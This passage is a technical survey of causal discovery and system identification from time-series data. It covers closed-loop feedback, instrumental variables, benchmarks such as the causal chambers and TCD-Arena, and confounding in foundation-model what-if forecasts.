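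For some systems, every trajectory has this problem. If the simpler equations were true, the ratio of the two temperatures would stay constant from any starting point. So a single record of the rooms cooling could never show that no heat passes between them.

*Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) shows that such cases are not negligible when many of a linear system's coefficients are exactly zero. Researchers often assume that they are, because without so many zeros, almost all linear systems with random coefficients are identifiable from one trajectory. For ten variables, if each coefficient has an 80% chance of being zero, the paper's formula implies that at least 29% of systems are unidentifiable from any single trajectory. This figure includes systems in which a variable has no effect on its own rate of change.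 If every variable instead decays at its own random rate, like the water in a leaking tank, the probability that a system is unidentifiable is zero. But identical components, like the two rooms, can still make a system unidentifiable.

Casolo and colleagues also tested SINDy and neural ODEs, which use a neural network to calculate the rates of change. They kept only the models that reproduced the recorded trajectory well. Even these models generally contained more errors about which variables affect which when the true system was sparser.

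Theoretical identifiability may also be of little use for large systems. Qiu and colleagues found that almost every random linear system is identifiable from a perfect trajectory, but that almost all become unidentifiable in practice as the number of variables grows.

Another difficulty is choosing which variables to include. In *Investigating SINDy as a Tool for Causal Discovery in Time Series Signals*, O'Brien, Weber and Kim compared SINDy with four causal discovery methods on six simulated systems. SINDy was competitive when the data contained only the systems' own variables. The researchers then added an equal number of variables that were pure noise. For the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, this raised SINDy's error score from 0.01 to 0.64, where 0 means every link is right. The score fell to 0.07 when they first used PCMCI to discard links.

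### Testing which variable is free

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Mechanistic Causality from Time Series*, use a different property of dynamical systems to find causes. They define X as a mechanistic cause of Y if X is an input of a dynamical system and Y is an output. An input can take any value next, whatever happened before, but an output has to follow from the system's past and its inputs. Their BeCaus test looks for this difference:

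1. Cut the record of X and Y into overlapping windows of equal length, each with a past and two future steps.
2. Choose one recorded past, and find all the weighted sums of windows that reproduce it. In a noise-free linear system with enough excitation, these sums give every future that could follow.
3. Check whether X can take any future values, and whether those values then determine Y. If so, X is the input and Y the output. Then check the reverse.

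Further checks test for hidden inputs. With these included, the test distinguishes six possibilities: no relation, an effect in either direction, an effect in either direction alongside a hidden input, and a hidden common cause. Liu and colleagues tried it on four simulated systems, using one record of 50 time steps from each. It was correct for all four, while Granger's test was correct only for the system with two unrelated variables.

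The guarantee requires a linear system whose equations don't change, with no noise and no delay between cause and effect. The analyst must also know roughly how much of the past is needed to determine the system's state. The output must not be able to jump to any value within one step. This rules out the voltage and current in a plain resistor, because either one determines the other. If there are hidden inputs, the components of each output must also satisfy a fixed linear equation at every moment. In one simulation, for example, the second output is always half the first.

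Real sensor logs rarely meet these conditions. If every reading contains random noise and the record is long, weighted sums of windows can reproduce any future. Both variables then appear free, so the test in its present form detects no relation between them. The test also fails if a controller calculates the input from the output, because the input is then no longer free.

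## What does automatic control do to the data?

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it and condensing the vapour that reaches the top. Part of the condensed liquid goes back into the column as reflux, and more reflux makes the top product purer. Siang and colleagues retell an example by the process engineer John MacGregor in which a column's records show high reflux when purity is low, because the controller and the operators add reflux when purity falls and cut it when purity rises. An analyst who ignored this would conclude that reflux makes the product less pure.

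The log of the heated room was misleading in a similar way, because the heater ran harder on cold days. But that heater reacted only to the outdoor temperature, so an analyst could compare minutes with the same outdoor temperature. The column's controller reacts to the purity, and therefore to everything that disturbs the purity, including things nobody recorded. An analyst can't correct for this by adjusting for background variables, however many are available.

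### Regression finds the controller

Let y be the purity and u the reflux, each expressed as a distance from its usual value, and let v stand for everything else that affects the purity. Suppose that the column and the controller follow these equations:

y = 2u + v

u = −3y

Solving these equations gives y = v/7 and u = −3v/7, so the controller shrinks every disturbance to a seventh of its size. All the records lie on the line y = −u/3, and a regression of y on u gives a slope of −1/3 instead of 2. This slope is the inverse of the controller's rule, and it would be the same if the effect of reflux were 5. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) points out that the same thing happens in systems that change over time. Methods based on correlations, which do not require the cause to come before the effect, return the inverse of the feedback.

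A longer log doesn't help determine the effect of reflux, because the same records also fit a distillation column in which reflux has no effect and the disturbances are a seventh as large.

Now suppose an engineer adds a random test signal r to the reflux, so that u = −3y + r. If r is independent of v and has the same variance, the solution is

y = (2r + v)/7

u = (r − 3v)/7

The regression slope is now (2 − 3)/(1 + 9) = −0.1, which still has the wrong sign because most of the variation in u is still the controller's reaction to v. The test signal r would need about 96 times the variance of v to bring the slope within 10% of the true effect. The engineer can instead recover the true effect without a stronger signal by dividing cov(y, r) by cov(u, r). These are 2/7 and 1/7 of the variance of r, so their ratio is exactly 2. The disturbance v drops out because it is uncorrelated with r.

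A variable used like this is called an *instrumental variable*. It must affect the input, be independent of the disturbances, and affect the output only through the input. An analyst can use the log to check whether r affects u, but justifying the other two conditions usually requires outside knowledge. They are easy to justify here because the engineer generated r at random and sent it only to the reflux valve.

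A smaller test signal requires a longer log for the same precision. With 10,000 independent records, the estimate of 2 has a standard error of about 0.07 if r varies as much as v, and about 0.7 if r varies a tenth as much.

Changes in the setpoint, which is the purity the controller aims for, can also serve as the instrument. This works only if the operators don't change the setpoint in response to the disturbances, such as worse raw material. The log must also contain the reflux, because the setpoint and the purity alone would show only that the column's effect multiplied by the controller's gain is 6, which might be 2 × 3 or 1 × 6. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for a process that responds gradually.

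Sometimes an engineer can find an instrument in an existing log. If the reflux valve's position u varies randomly around the controller's command, and the controller's program shows that the command is −3y, then u + 3y equals the random variation, which can serve as the instrument in place of r.

For systems with dynamics, the engineer uses a ratio of responses instead of a ratio of covariances, dividing the output's estimated response to the setpoint by the input's. Okajima (2026) proves in *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation* that a version of this method works for systems whose behaviour changes in a regular cycle, even if they are unstable without their controllers. Engineers could not switch off the controllers of such unstable systems, which include some spacecraft, to collect cleaner data.

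### Strong links with no correlation

Feedback also misleads methods that search for the causal graph. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that holds a variable P at zero against a disturbance D. The controller's output O adds to the disturbance, so P = O + D. The controller is an integrating one, meaning that its output keeps changing for as long as there is an error. In this case O changes at a rate of −100 × P per second. The disturbance fluctuates over about a second, while the controller responds within about a hundredth of a second. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were:

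| Variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| D and P | Yes, from D to P | 0.043 |
| O and D | None | −0.999 |

An analyst who linked only strongly correlated variables would connect the controller's output to the disturbance and leave out the variable between them. Kennaway gives the example of a candle placed near a thermostat, which makes the furnace run less and the rest of the house cooler. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a way the furnace could sense candles.

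These results violate faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. The cancellation in the machine with the cooling flow needed exact coefficients, but Kennaway's zero correlation between O and P does not depend on the controller's gain. P is always proportional to the rate at which O changes. Because O fluctuates within limits, it passes each level about as often on the way up as on the way down, so it is uncorrelated with its own rate of change and therefore with P. The correlation of −0.999 between O and D also results from the control, since any controller that keeps P near zero must keep O close to −D.

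The correlation between D and P is small but not zero. Since O and P are uncorrelated and P = O + D, it must equal the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. The controller made P vary 23.2 times less than D, so the correlation is 1/23.2, or 0.043, and a better controller would make it smaller. Kennaway treats this value as indistinguishable from zero, because two unrelated signals of this kind can easily have a correlation of 0.05 by chance over 1,000 seconds, but a long enough record would confirm that the correlation is real.

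### Is there really no method that copes?

Kennaway concludes that no method that requires faithfulness can be applied to control systems, and that no extension of the standard discovery methods can work on them. This is convincing for methods that use only readings taken at the same moment, but other kinds of records contain more information.

Fast sampling makes the controller easy to find. The simulation used one-millisecond steps, and in each step O changes by exactly −0.1 × P. A regression of the next change in O on the present value of P fits perfectly and shows that P influences O. If the recorded values of O had random errors of about 1% of its usual variation, the correlation would weaken to about −0.3 but would still be unmistakable in a million records. If the logger stored only one reading every two seconds, the disturbance would change completely between readings, and O and P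 would look like unrelated noise.

If nobody recorded D, even perfect, fast records of O and P can't show how the controller's output affects P. The records also fit a model in which O reacts to P but has no effect on it, and P is a small disturbance of its own. The column's log likewise determined the controller's rule but not the effect of the reflux.

Even when most of the disturbance is recorded, P can be hard to estimate. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the log included a part of D that accounted for 90% of D's variance. P is the sum of O and all of D, but the sum of O and the recorded part had a correlation of only 0.13 with P. This is because the unrecorded part, though small compared with D, varied about seven times as much as P.

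Imperfect control makes some links visible. If the controller only halved the variation, the correlation between D and P would be 0.5. The correlation between O and P would still be zero, and Kennaway also found it to be zero when the disturbance fluctuated ten times faster than the controller could respond. The output of a *proportional* controller is a fixed multiple of the error, which is the difference between the setpoint and P, so knowing the setpoint is enough to reveal the link between P and O. In Kennaway's simulation of such a controller, the output had a correlation of −0.04 with P but 1.000 with the error.

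Some methods don't assume faithfulness. In *Signal selection for estimation and identification in networks of dynamic systems*, Materassi and Salapaka (2019) estimate single links in networks with loops when nobody can inject a test signal or measure the disturbances. They predict one signal from several others, chosen so that one part of the prediction formula equals the link they want. Choosing these signals requires knowing at least part of the network's graph in advance. Kennaway's proposed experiment is to disturb something that ought to change P. If P hardly moves while another variable moves to oppose the disturbance, a controller is probably at work.

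### When closed-loop data are enough

Engineers have long had to work with closed-loop data, meaning data recorded while a controller or operator adjusts inputs in response to outputs, because switching off a controller can be dangerous or spoil the product. To see what they need, take a heated room with a thermostat that adjusts the heater in proportion to the error. Let y be the room's temperature relative to the setpoint and u the heater's power relative to its usual level, with one reading an hour:

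y(t+1) = 0.9 × y(t) + 0.5 × u(t) + noise

u(t) = −0.4 × y(t)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives y(t+1) = 0.7 × y(t) + noise. The log determines the 0.7 but not the two coefficients that produce it. A heater with no effect in a room with a coefficient of 0.7 fits equally well. So does a heater with an effect of 1 in a room with a coefficient of 1.1, whose temperature would be unstable without the thermostat. Gustavsson and colleagues note that knowing the controller's gain, here 0.4, does not help.

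One of several ways to identify a process under feedback is to add a test signal or move the setpoint. Linear feedback of any form does not prevent identification if there are as many independent test signals as process inputs, the signals vary enough, and there is a delay somewhere in the loop. Weerts and colleagues show that a test signal at the input of a simple loop with a disturbance at its output makes both the process and the controller identifiable.

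Another way is to switch between controllers. If the gain is 0.4 in one month and 0.8 in the next, the log gives 0.7 for the first month and 0.5 for the second. Writing *a* for the room's coefficient and *b* for the heater's effect, the engineer has two equations:

a − 0.4 × b = 0.7

a − 0.8 × b = 0.5

The only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. For a process with one input and one output, two sufficiently different controllers are enough, as long as the process stays the same.

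Data from a controller that never changes can also be enough if the controller is complicated or slow. Suppose the thermostat reacts to the previous hour's temperature, so that u(t) = −0.4 × y(t−1). The log then follows y(t+1) = 0.9 × y(t) − 0.2 × y(t−1) + noise, and the engineer can read off the 0.9 and divide 0.2 by 0.4 to get the heater's effect. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derives the exact conditions for processes with one input, one output and no test signal. Roughly, the controller must use old enough readings, or the delay must be long enough, compared with the process's memory. *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification* (Shardt and Huang) reports that records without setpoint changes were usable only with sufficiently long delays or fast sampling.

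This solution depends on knowing how long the process's memory is. If the room's temperature could depend directly on its values in the last *two* hours, the slow thermostat's log would also fit a heater that has no effect. Gustavsson and colleagues show that we cannot use the same data to choose between the two models, because both predict the same records.

The estimated effect also depends on how the disturbances are modeled. Suppose that reflux affects the purity one step later, so that y(t+1) = 2 × u(t) + v(t+1), and that a gentler controller sets u(t) = −0.3 × y(t). If each disturbance is independent of earlier ones, an ordinary regression gives the correct 2, because the controller can't react to a disturbance that hasn't happened yet. If 90% of each disturbance carries over to the next step, the same regression gives −2.2. An engineer who estimates the carry-over together with the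 effect gets two solutions that fit equally well, the true effect of 2 and an effect of −3 with disturbances that tend to change sign at every step. Knowing that raw materials drift would be enough to choose the first, because drift makes disturbances persist from one step to the next.

The usual direct method fits the process as if there were no feedback. *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* shows that this method stops converging to the right answer when sensors are noisy or when the disturbances to the input and output are related. A method that predicts the input and output together can handle both cases.

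Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson (1975), in *On the Accuracy Problem in Identification*, found that when there is a limit on how much the output may vary, experiments with feedback can be more accurate than experiments without it. In the original column, suppose the variance of the purity may be at most 1% above that of v. Without the controller, v accounts for almost all the permitted variance, and the largest permitted test signal gives a standard error of 0.2 after 10,000 records. The controller suppresses v so well that the engineer can use a much larger test signal, which reduces the standard error to 0.02. As a rule of thumb, Gustavsson and colleagues recommend controlling the process as tightly as possible, then adding a test signal large enough to bring the output to its limit.

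Thornhill (2005) describes a way to excite a control loop without designing a test signal. A device in the feedback path rounds the signal to coarse steps, which keeps the loop moving. Learning from the loop this way still requires someone to alter it.

Physical equations can sometimes replace the missing excitation. Anantharaman and colleagues studied a heat exchanger that gradually gets dirty while a controller keeps the outgoing cold stream at its target temperature by heating the incoming hot stream. Without deliberate changes to the setpoint or the incoming cold stream, the data still determine the heat transfer coefficient, which measures how well heat passes through the dirty surface, though not the whole model. This requires the engineer to know the energy balance, the flow rates and the exchanger's dimensions. The heat that the cold stream picks up must equal the coefficient multiplied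 by the surface area and the temperature difference between the streams. With the values from their simulation, when the cold stream warms by 10 degrees, the hot outlet is 2.1 degrees warmer than the cold outlet if the exchanger is clean, and 2.4 degrees warmer if the coefficient has fallen by a tenth. Their proof covers only proportional controllers.

### Searching plant archives

Most plants already have years of records, and some stretches may contain enough excitation by accident. Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues, in *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data*, searched the archive of a chemical plant for such stretches. It covered 195 control loops over 37 months, with four readings a minute and about 1.15 billion samples in total. Their algorithm applies four tests in order of difficulty:

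1. Look for a change in the setpoint or, if the loop is in manual mode, in the input.
2. Check that the output then varies noticeably.
3. Check that small errors in the data would not greatly change the fitted coefficients.
4. Use a Granger test to check that past inputs improve the prediction of the output.

The search took less than three hours on a desktop computer and kept about 1.45% of the samples. This averaged about 16 days per loop, but flow loops supplied many of the stretches because their setpoints changed often. The algorithm found every period in which the plant's engineers were known to have run experiments, and models fitted to these periods were very similar to the engineers' own. The Granger test was needed as well as the three simpler tests. In one temperature loop, an outside disturbance changed the output a great deal while the input barely moved, and only the Granger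 test rejected this stretch.

The algorithm skips all periods in which a controller was working towards a constant setpoint. Theory allows some of these periods to be informative, but Bittencourt and colleagues say that in their experience they very rarely lead to useful models, even very simple ones. The error would shrink if the controller let more of the disturbances through, but it is designed to suppress them. The 1.45% is the share that passed these tests, and the share that would give a correct causal effect could be smaller. In cascade control, for example, one controller's output is another's setpoint, and changes in that setpoint are a valid instrument only if the first controller isn't reacting to the same disturbances that affect the second loop.

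Data from periods in manual mode need the same caution. Siang and colleagues advise analysts to check whether each loop was in automatic or manual mode, which many archives record. But the operators of MacGregor's column also added reflux when the purity fell, and an operator who does this by hand creates the same feedback even though the archive lists the loop as manual.

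## How well do discovery methods work on machines whose structure is known?

An engineer who runs a discovery method on a plant's archive usually can't check the resulting graph. To learn how often such graphs are right, researchers need systems whose causal structure they already know. Mogensen and colleagues recommend engineered systems because people understand the overall behaviour of a system built for a specific purpose, experts know how it was put together, and operators can intervene by changing its inputs. Biological systems rarely offer these advantages. One popular test uses 853 records of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, with a reference graph of 17 arrows. But *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) notes that several researchers have challenged this graph, so a method that disagrees with it may be right.

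Two common scores are precision, the share of reported arrows that are real, and recall, the share of real arrows that the method reports. Both are hard to interpret without knowing how well random guessing would score. With 20 variables, 380 arrows are possible. If 39 are real, as in one version of the light tunnel described below, a randomly chosen arrow is right about 10% of the time.

### The causal chambers

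In *The Causal Chambers* (2024), Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann describe two computer-controlled devices they built to test causal discovery methods. The wind tunnel has two fans, an adjustable hatch and several barometers. In the light tunnel, coloured light passes through two rotating polarisers, and sensors measure its brightness along the way. The angle between the polarisers determines how much light gets through both. The computer can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41.

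The researchers based the true graphs on physics and experiments on individual effects, then checked them with further randomised experiments. An arrow from X to Y means that setting X changes later readings of Y. A missing arrow is less certain, because the experiments may have missed small effects. Some hidden common causes also remain, such as the outside atmospheric pressure, which affects all the barometers.

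Gamella and colleagues tried three discovery methods. They ran GES, which searches for the graph that best balances fit and simplicity, on 10,000 records from the light tunnel. They gave UT-IGSP another 1,000 records from each of several experiments, because it can also use experimental data without knowing which variable the experimenter changed. They ran PCMCI+, which tests for lagged and same-time links, on 10,000 records from the wind tunnel.

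GES and UT-IGSP both found the strong, linear effects of the light source on the sensors and on the electric current. Both had difficulty detecting the effects of the polarisers and of some small extra lamps. The polarisers' effect is nonlinear: light dims whichever way a polariser turns away from alignment, so a method that looks for linear relationships can miss it. The extra lamps make a visible difference only when the main light is dim or the polarisers block it. The researchers also tried UT-IGSP at a range of significance levels and reported the one that best matched the true graph. A plant engineer could not choose the level this way, because they would not have the true graph.

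PCMCI+ missed most of the true links in the wind tunnel and performed about as well as random guessing, although Gamella and colleagues point out that the data matched the conditions the method is intended for. In one respect the data were easier to analyze than a plant's log, because the computer moved the fans and other controls at random, without reacting to the sensors. But these movements were random walks, and Bai, who used the chambers to test forecasters, notes that two independent random walks often look correlated over a short stretch. The result shows that a method can fail on data that appear to meet its requirements, but one recording and one choice of settings aren't enough to show that PCMCI+ generally fails on real machines.

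Experiments help, but they don't remove all the errors. *CausalArena* (2026) reports results for GIES, a version of GES that uses interventions, on a light-tunnel graph with 57 arrows among 38 variables. GIES had a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.72, which means it reported about 98 arrows, of which 41 were real. A random arrow would be right only 4% of the time. Another common score, the structural Hamming distance, counts the changes needed to turn the reported graph into the true one. GIES's graph needed 71 changes, more than the 57 that an empty graph would need.

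### A refrigeration plant and a river network

The chambers are small, and their makers warn that methods that work on them may not work on larger systems. The plant that Mogensen and colleagues studied is much larger. It cools helium to 4.5 degrees above absolute zero for the accelerator of the European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Sweden. The data contain 233 sensor series from three periods of a few days each. Operators kept the plant's settings constant within each period but changed them between periods.

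Engineers who had worked extensively with the plant drew its causal graph. The arrows run between subsystems, such as turbines and compressors, and mostly follow physical connections. The engineers also marked each arrow as strong or weak. They had to make choices that other experts might have made differently. For example, they divided the heat exchangers among the turbines and left out a unit that interacts with all six turbines, because they expected its influence to be weak in stable operation. Mogensen and colleagues doubt that such a complex system has a single correct graph, and they advise against reading much into small differences between methods' scores.

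They did not score any discovery methods themselves. A simple Granger test between pairs of subsystems, run on one hour of data, recovered some of the expert graph. Anyone running a fuller test must first decide how to represent each subsystem using its sensor data. For example, the high-pressure compressor is a single node in the graph and has 22 sensors.

The direction of a river's flow is at least as certain as that of a coolant in a machine. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) contains five years of readings, taken every 15 minutes, from 666 measuring stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. More water at one station means more water later at the stations downstream. The researchers used official records, remote sensing and Wikipedia to work out which station feeds which, and checked every link by hand. Rain is a hidden common cause, since a storm can raise many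 rivers at once.

The full graphs are too large for most methods, so researchers test the methods on small groups of stations. If five stations form a connected group and no river splits, four of the 20 possible arrows are real, so a random arrow is right 20% of the time. Stein and colleagues also built some deliberately naive methods for comparison. One draws an arrow from the river with the smaller average flow to the river with the larger, and another looks at which station's readings lag behind the other's. They found that such simple methods can work where many discovery methods do poorly. The first rule works because rivers usually grow as they flow downstream. General methods don't include this knowledge about rivers, and it would be useless for the refrigeration plant.

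### Simulated batch plants

A recorded system has a fixed set of difficulties, so a poor score can't be traced to any one of them. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) avoids this problem with a program that generates simulated batch plants, which run the same recipe repeatedly. The task is to find the recorded variables that directly affect a target, such as product quality. A standard plant has 20 recorded variables, one to four direct causes and 200 batches of data. The other variables are decoys. Some affect the target only through the direct causes, some respond to the target, and some merely share a hidden cause with a direct cause.

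The program draws each plant's true graph, and Ziletti checked a tenth of the plants by simulating interventions. Shifting a direct cause changed the target, but shifting a variable that only shares a hidden cause with the target had no effect on it.

Each difficulty has its own setting. One determines how strongly a hidden factor, such as the purity of a raw material, moves a direct cause and its decoys together. Another adds a random extra delay to each batch. A third determines how tightly a controller holds one of the direct causes at its setpoint by moving a valve. Ziletti varied these and other settings one at a time, then in combination, for a total of 119 configurations with ten plants each.

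Four of the eight methods appeared earlier: lagged correlation, Granger's test, PC and PCMCI+. VARLiNGAM extends LiNGAM to time series. DYNOTEARS fits all the links at once and drops the small ones. SpaceTime searches for the causes that give the shortest description of the target's data, and it can fit curved relationships. DoubleML uses machine learning to remove what the other variables explain, then estimates the effect of each candidate cause. The table shows how many of the ten plants had a direct cause as each method's first choice. A random choice would be right on one or two.

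| Method | Standard plant | Tight controller | Varying delays | Strong hidden causes | Weak effects | Five difficulties combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagged correlation | 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Granger | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| PC | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| PCMCI+ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| VARLiNGAM | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| DYNOTEARS | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SpaceTime | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
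| DoubleML | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

In the "weak effects" column, the direct causes account for about 10% of the target's variation instead of 70%. Downstream measurements then follow the target more closely than its causes do, and lagged correlation chose a downstream measurement on all ten plants. The last column combines fairly weak effects with strong hidden causes, strong links among the recorded variables, strong downstream measurements and causes that matter only in pairs, such as a temperature that affects quality only in combination with the amount of a raw material.

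A tight controller did little harm here, although Kennaway's simulated controller made the correlation between directly linked variables vanish. This is partly because the setpoint in these plants follows a recipe and varies from batch to batch, so the controlled variable still moves. Most plants also have other direct causes that nobody controls, and a method needs only one correct choice to score a point. Ziletti also removed the disturbance that the controller counteracts from the list of candidates, because the controller may hide the disturbance's effect completely. The column therefore provides little evidence about plants that run at a constant setpoint.

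An engineer would receive a method's whole list of causes, not just its first choice. On the standard plants, lagged correlation listed 18 of the 19 candidates as causes and Granger's test listed 17, which is hardly better than no answer. PCMCI+, SpaceTime and DoubleML listed one to three. Across all 119 configurations, their precision was between 0.69 and 0.74, compared with 0.13 for a random list. With the combined difficulties, their precision fell to about 0.5, and DoubleML returned an empty list for two-thirds of the plants. When random sensor error made up half of the variance of every reading, the precision of PCMCI+ dropped from 0.79 to 0.47.

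Some results depend on a threshold the user has to choose. With the thresholds from its original paper, DYNOTEARS found no causes for 72% of the plants. With thresholds ten times lower, its top-ranked cause was correct for 85% of them. An engineer couldn't tell from an ordinary log which setting was better.

The benchmark also makes decoys easier to rule out than they might be in a real plant. Almost every pair of recorded variables shares a hidden cause, but hidden causes that affect the decoys reach the target only through its recorded direct causes. If the sensors are accurate, a method can therefore rule out every decoy in principle, either by holding the direct causes fixed or by using time order. In a real plant, impure raw material might change a sensor reading and also spoil the product by a route that nobody records. That sensor could then look like a cause of the spoilage, however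 much data the engineer collected.

### Breaking the assumptions one by one

In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on simulated time series with five or seven variables. They broke 33 assumptions, each at five levels of severity, by introducing problems such as sensor noise, hidden causes, cancelling effects, missing readings and equations that change over time. They applied ten methods to the data in about 30 million runs.

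The main score was the number of wrong or missing links divided by the number of true ones, so a perfect graph scores 0 and a graph with no links scores 1. For lagged links, a simple table of correlations averaged 0.58. VARLiNGAM did best with 0.41, just ahead of a Granger-style regression on all the variables together, with 0.42. PCMCI+ scored 0.54, and its predecessor PCMCI did slightly worse than the correlations, with 0.60. These averages overstate the methods' accuracy, because the researchers chose each method's settings by its results and then used whichever threshold best matched the true graph.

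VARLiNGAM did well even though it assumes non-Gaussian noise and most of the simulated noise was Gaussian. The assumption matters mainly for finding the direction of same-time links, because time order already gives the direction of lagged ones. On same-time links, VARLiNGAM scored only 0.69, while DYNOTEARS scored 0.52.

The ranking differs from Ziletti's, where PCMCI+ was far more precise than VARLiNGAM. One likely reason is that VARLiNGAM's lists in Ziletti's test averaged seven or eight candidates. A threshold chosen in hindsight would have shortened them. A practitioner therefore can't choose a method based on one benchmark alone.

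In *TCD-Arena*, setting the maximum lag too short worsened VARLiNGAM's score for lagged links from 0.41 to 0.78, while setting it too long worsened it by only 0.02. The other methods that need this setting showed a similar pattern, so a generous maximum is safer. *TCD-Arena* doesn't cover feedback within a single time step or the false loops that appear when a logger averages over long intervals, although both are common in plant data.

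### Clues that only simulations contain

A method can also do well on simulated data for the wrong reason. Yu, Pychynski and Huber (2025), in *Causal Mechanism Estimation in Multi-Sensor Systems Across Multiple Domains*, simulate a factory's leak test, in which air flows into a chamber and a sensor measures the pressure before and after a wait. In one version, their equations are:

temperature = noise

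flow = noise

pressure before = temperature + flow + noise

pressure after = pressure before + noise

Every noise term has a variance of 1 and is independent of the others. The variances of the four variables are therefore 1, 1, 3 and 4. Sorting the variables by variance and regressing each one on those before it would give exactly the right graph, without any other evidence about the order. This would be unreliable on a real log, because variances depend on the units of measurement.

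In 2021, Alexander Reisach and colleagues warned that simulated data often contain such clues and that discovery methods can exploit them. Rescaling every variable to the same variance doesn't remove every clue. In the leak test, the other variables explain 50% of the variation in temperature and in flow, 83% in the first pressure and 75% in the second. Rescaling doesn't change these percentages, so the two variables without causes still stand out.

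Ziletti tested both clues. Choosing the candidate with the lowest variance gave a direct cause on 9% of the plants, and choosing the least predictable candidate did so on 6%, both below the 13% expected by chance. The better methods were therefore not relying on either shortcut on these plants. Ferdous and colleagues raise a separate concern, that researchers sometimes tailor simulated data to the strengths of their own method.

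Even without such clues, simulated data can make a test too easy. Gamella and colleagues gave a formula-finding program measurements of the light passing through the two polarisers, which follows a known law. In five runs from different random starting points, the program produced different formulas that all fitted about equally well. Given simulated data from the same law plus Gaussian noise instead, it found the correct formula every time.

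### What a partly correct graph is good for

An engineer rarely needs the whole graph, and a short list of possible causes is useful when a batch fails. Across Ziletti's plants, PCMCI+ reduced about 19 candidates to two or three, of which fewer than one was wrong on average. Testing three variables takes much less work than testing 19, and would show which, if any, are wrong. But the list can omit a real cause, and testing only the listed variables would not reveal the omission.

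*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reports similar evidence from a real device, using 52 cases from the light tunnel to test methods that trace a fault to the variable where it began. When the data included that variable, three of the methods found it in 88%, 90% and 100% of the cases. When it was hidden, the task was to find the variables it directly affected. The method that had scored 100% then scored 50%, and another dropped by 21 points. The third, which its developers had designed to handle hidden causes, still scored 87%.

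Combining methods can also help, since they fail in different ways. In *TCD-Arena*, Stein and colleagues used separate simulated data to train a simple weighted combination of the methods' outputs. It scored 0.36 for lagged links, better than any single method. But the weights came from simulations with known graphs, so they may not be the best ones for a particular plant.

Ziletti suggests that engineers generate simulated plants that resemble their own and test a method on these before trusting it with real data. They can copy the number of sensors, the length of the log and the controllers, but would have to guess how strong the hidden causes are and whether any affect the target directly.

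## Why can an accurate forecaster answer what-if questions wrongly?

A discovery method returns a graph, which an engineer still has to turn into predictions. Many planners skip this step and ask a forecasting program their what-if questions directly. Increasingly, these programs are time-series foundation models, neural networks trained once on a huge collection of series and then applied to new series without further training. Amazon's Chronos-2, for example, has 120 million parameters and can take up to 8,192 past time steps as input.

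*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting model that can use a second variable, such as a price or a heater setting. The user supplies that variable's past and future values along with the target's history. The model has never seen this pair of series, so it has to infer from the two histories how they are related. It learned to do this mostly from artificial data, which its developers made by combining simple series with random functions.

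A user can enter a different plan and run the forecast again. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) did this with a shop's sales in an extended version of *Chronos-2*. The forecast rose when they entered heavy promotions and fell when they entered none. It also rose and fell with the number of customers, and they concluded that the model can serve as a "simulator for strategic planning". Nixtla's *What-If Forecasting*, a tutorial for the forecasting model TimeGPT, suggests that retailers compare pricing scenarios in the same way. The difference between two forecasts may not be an effect of the plan, even if the plan is all that changed between the runs. A plan can change a forecast without having any effect on the outcome if it is evidence about something else.

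### What the best possible forecaster returns

Suppose the log of the heated room leaves out the outdoor temperature, and a forecaster must predict next week's room temperature with the heater running steadily at either 1 or 2 kilowatts. Because the rule runs the heater harder in cold weather, the best forecast is 2.5 degrees lower for 2 kilowatts than for 1. This forecast is correct if the rule still controls the heater, since 2 kilowatts then means cold weather. If the operator overrides the rule, however, the extra kilowatt warms the room by 10 degrees. The forecast difference is the sum of this 10-degree rise and a 12.5-degree drop from the colder weather that goes with the higher setting under the rule.

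Bai proves a general version of this. A model that minimises its squared error on observational data would ideally return E[Y | c, X = x], the average future outcome Y in cases with the same recorded history c and the same future input x. Call this forecast f(c, x). Raising the planned input by δ then changes it by

f(c, x + δ) − f(c, x) = E[Y | c, do(X = x + δ)] − E[Y | c, do(X = x)] + B

The first two terms on the right give the true effect. The bias B is how much more the average outcome changes when X happens to be higher than when somebody sets it higher. B is zero if the variables the model uses block every back-door path from the planned input to the outcome. For the room, this means giving the model next week's outdoor temperatures along with the plan. The forecasts would then differ by 10 degrees, provided the heater had varied around its rule in the past.

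The proof doesn't depend on the model's design or size. If back-door paths remain open, a model's answer gets closer to the biased answer as its forecasts improve.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) had made a similar argument about models that learn from recordings of experts. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the one with the prize, but the recordings don't include this knowledge. A model trained on them has only seen opened boxes with prizes. If it then picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is 50%. The error disappears if the recordings include the prize's location and the model is told it before choosing.

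### A confounder with an adjustable strength

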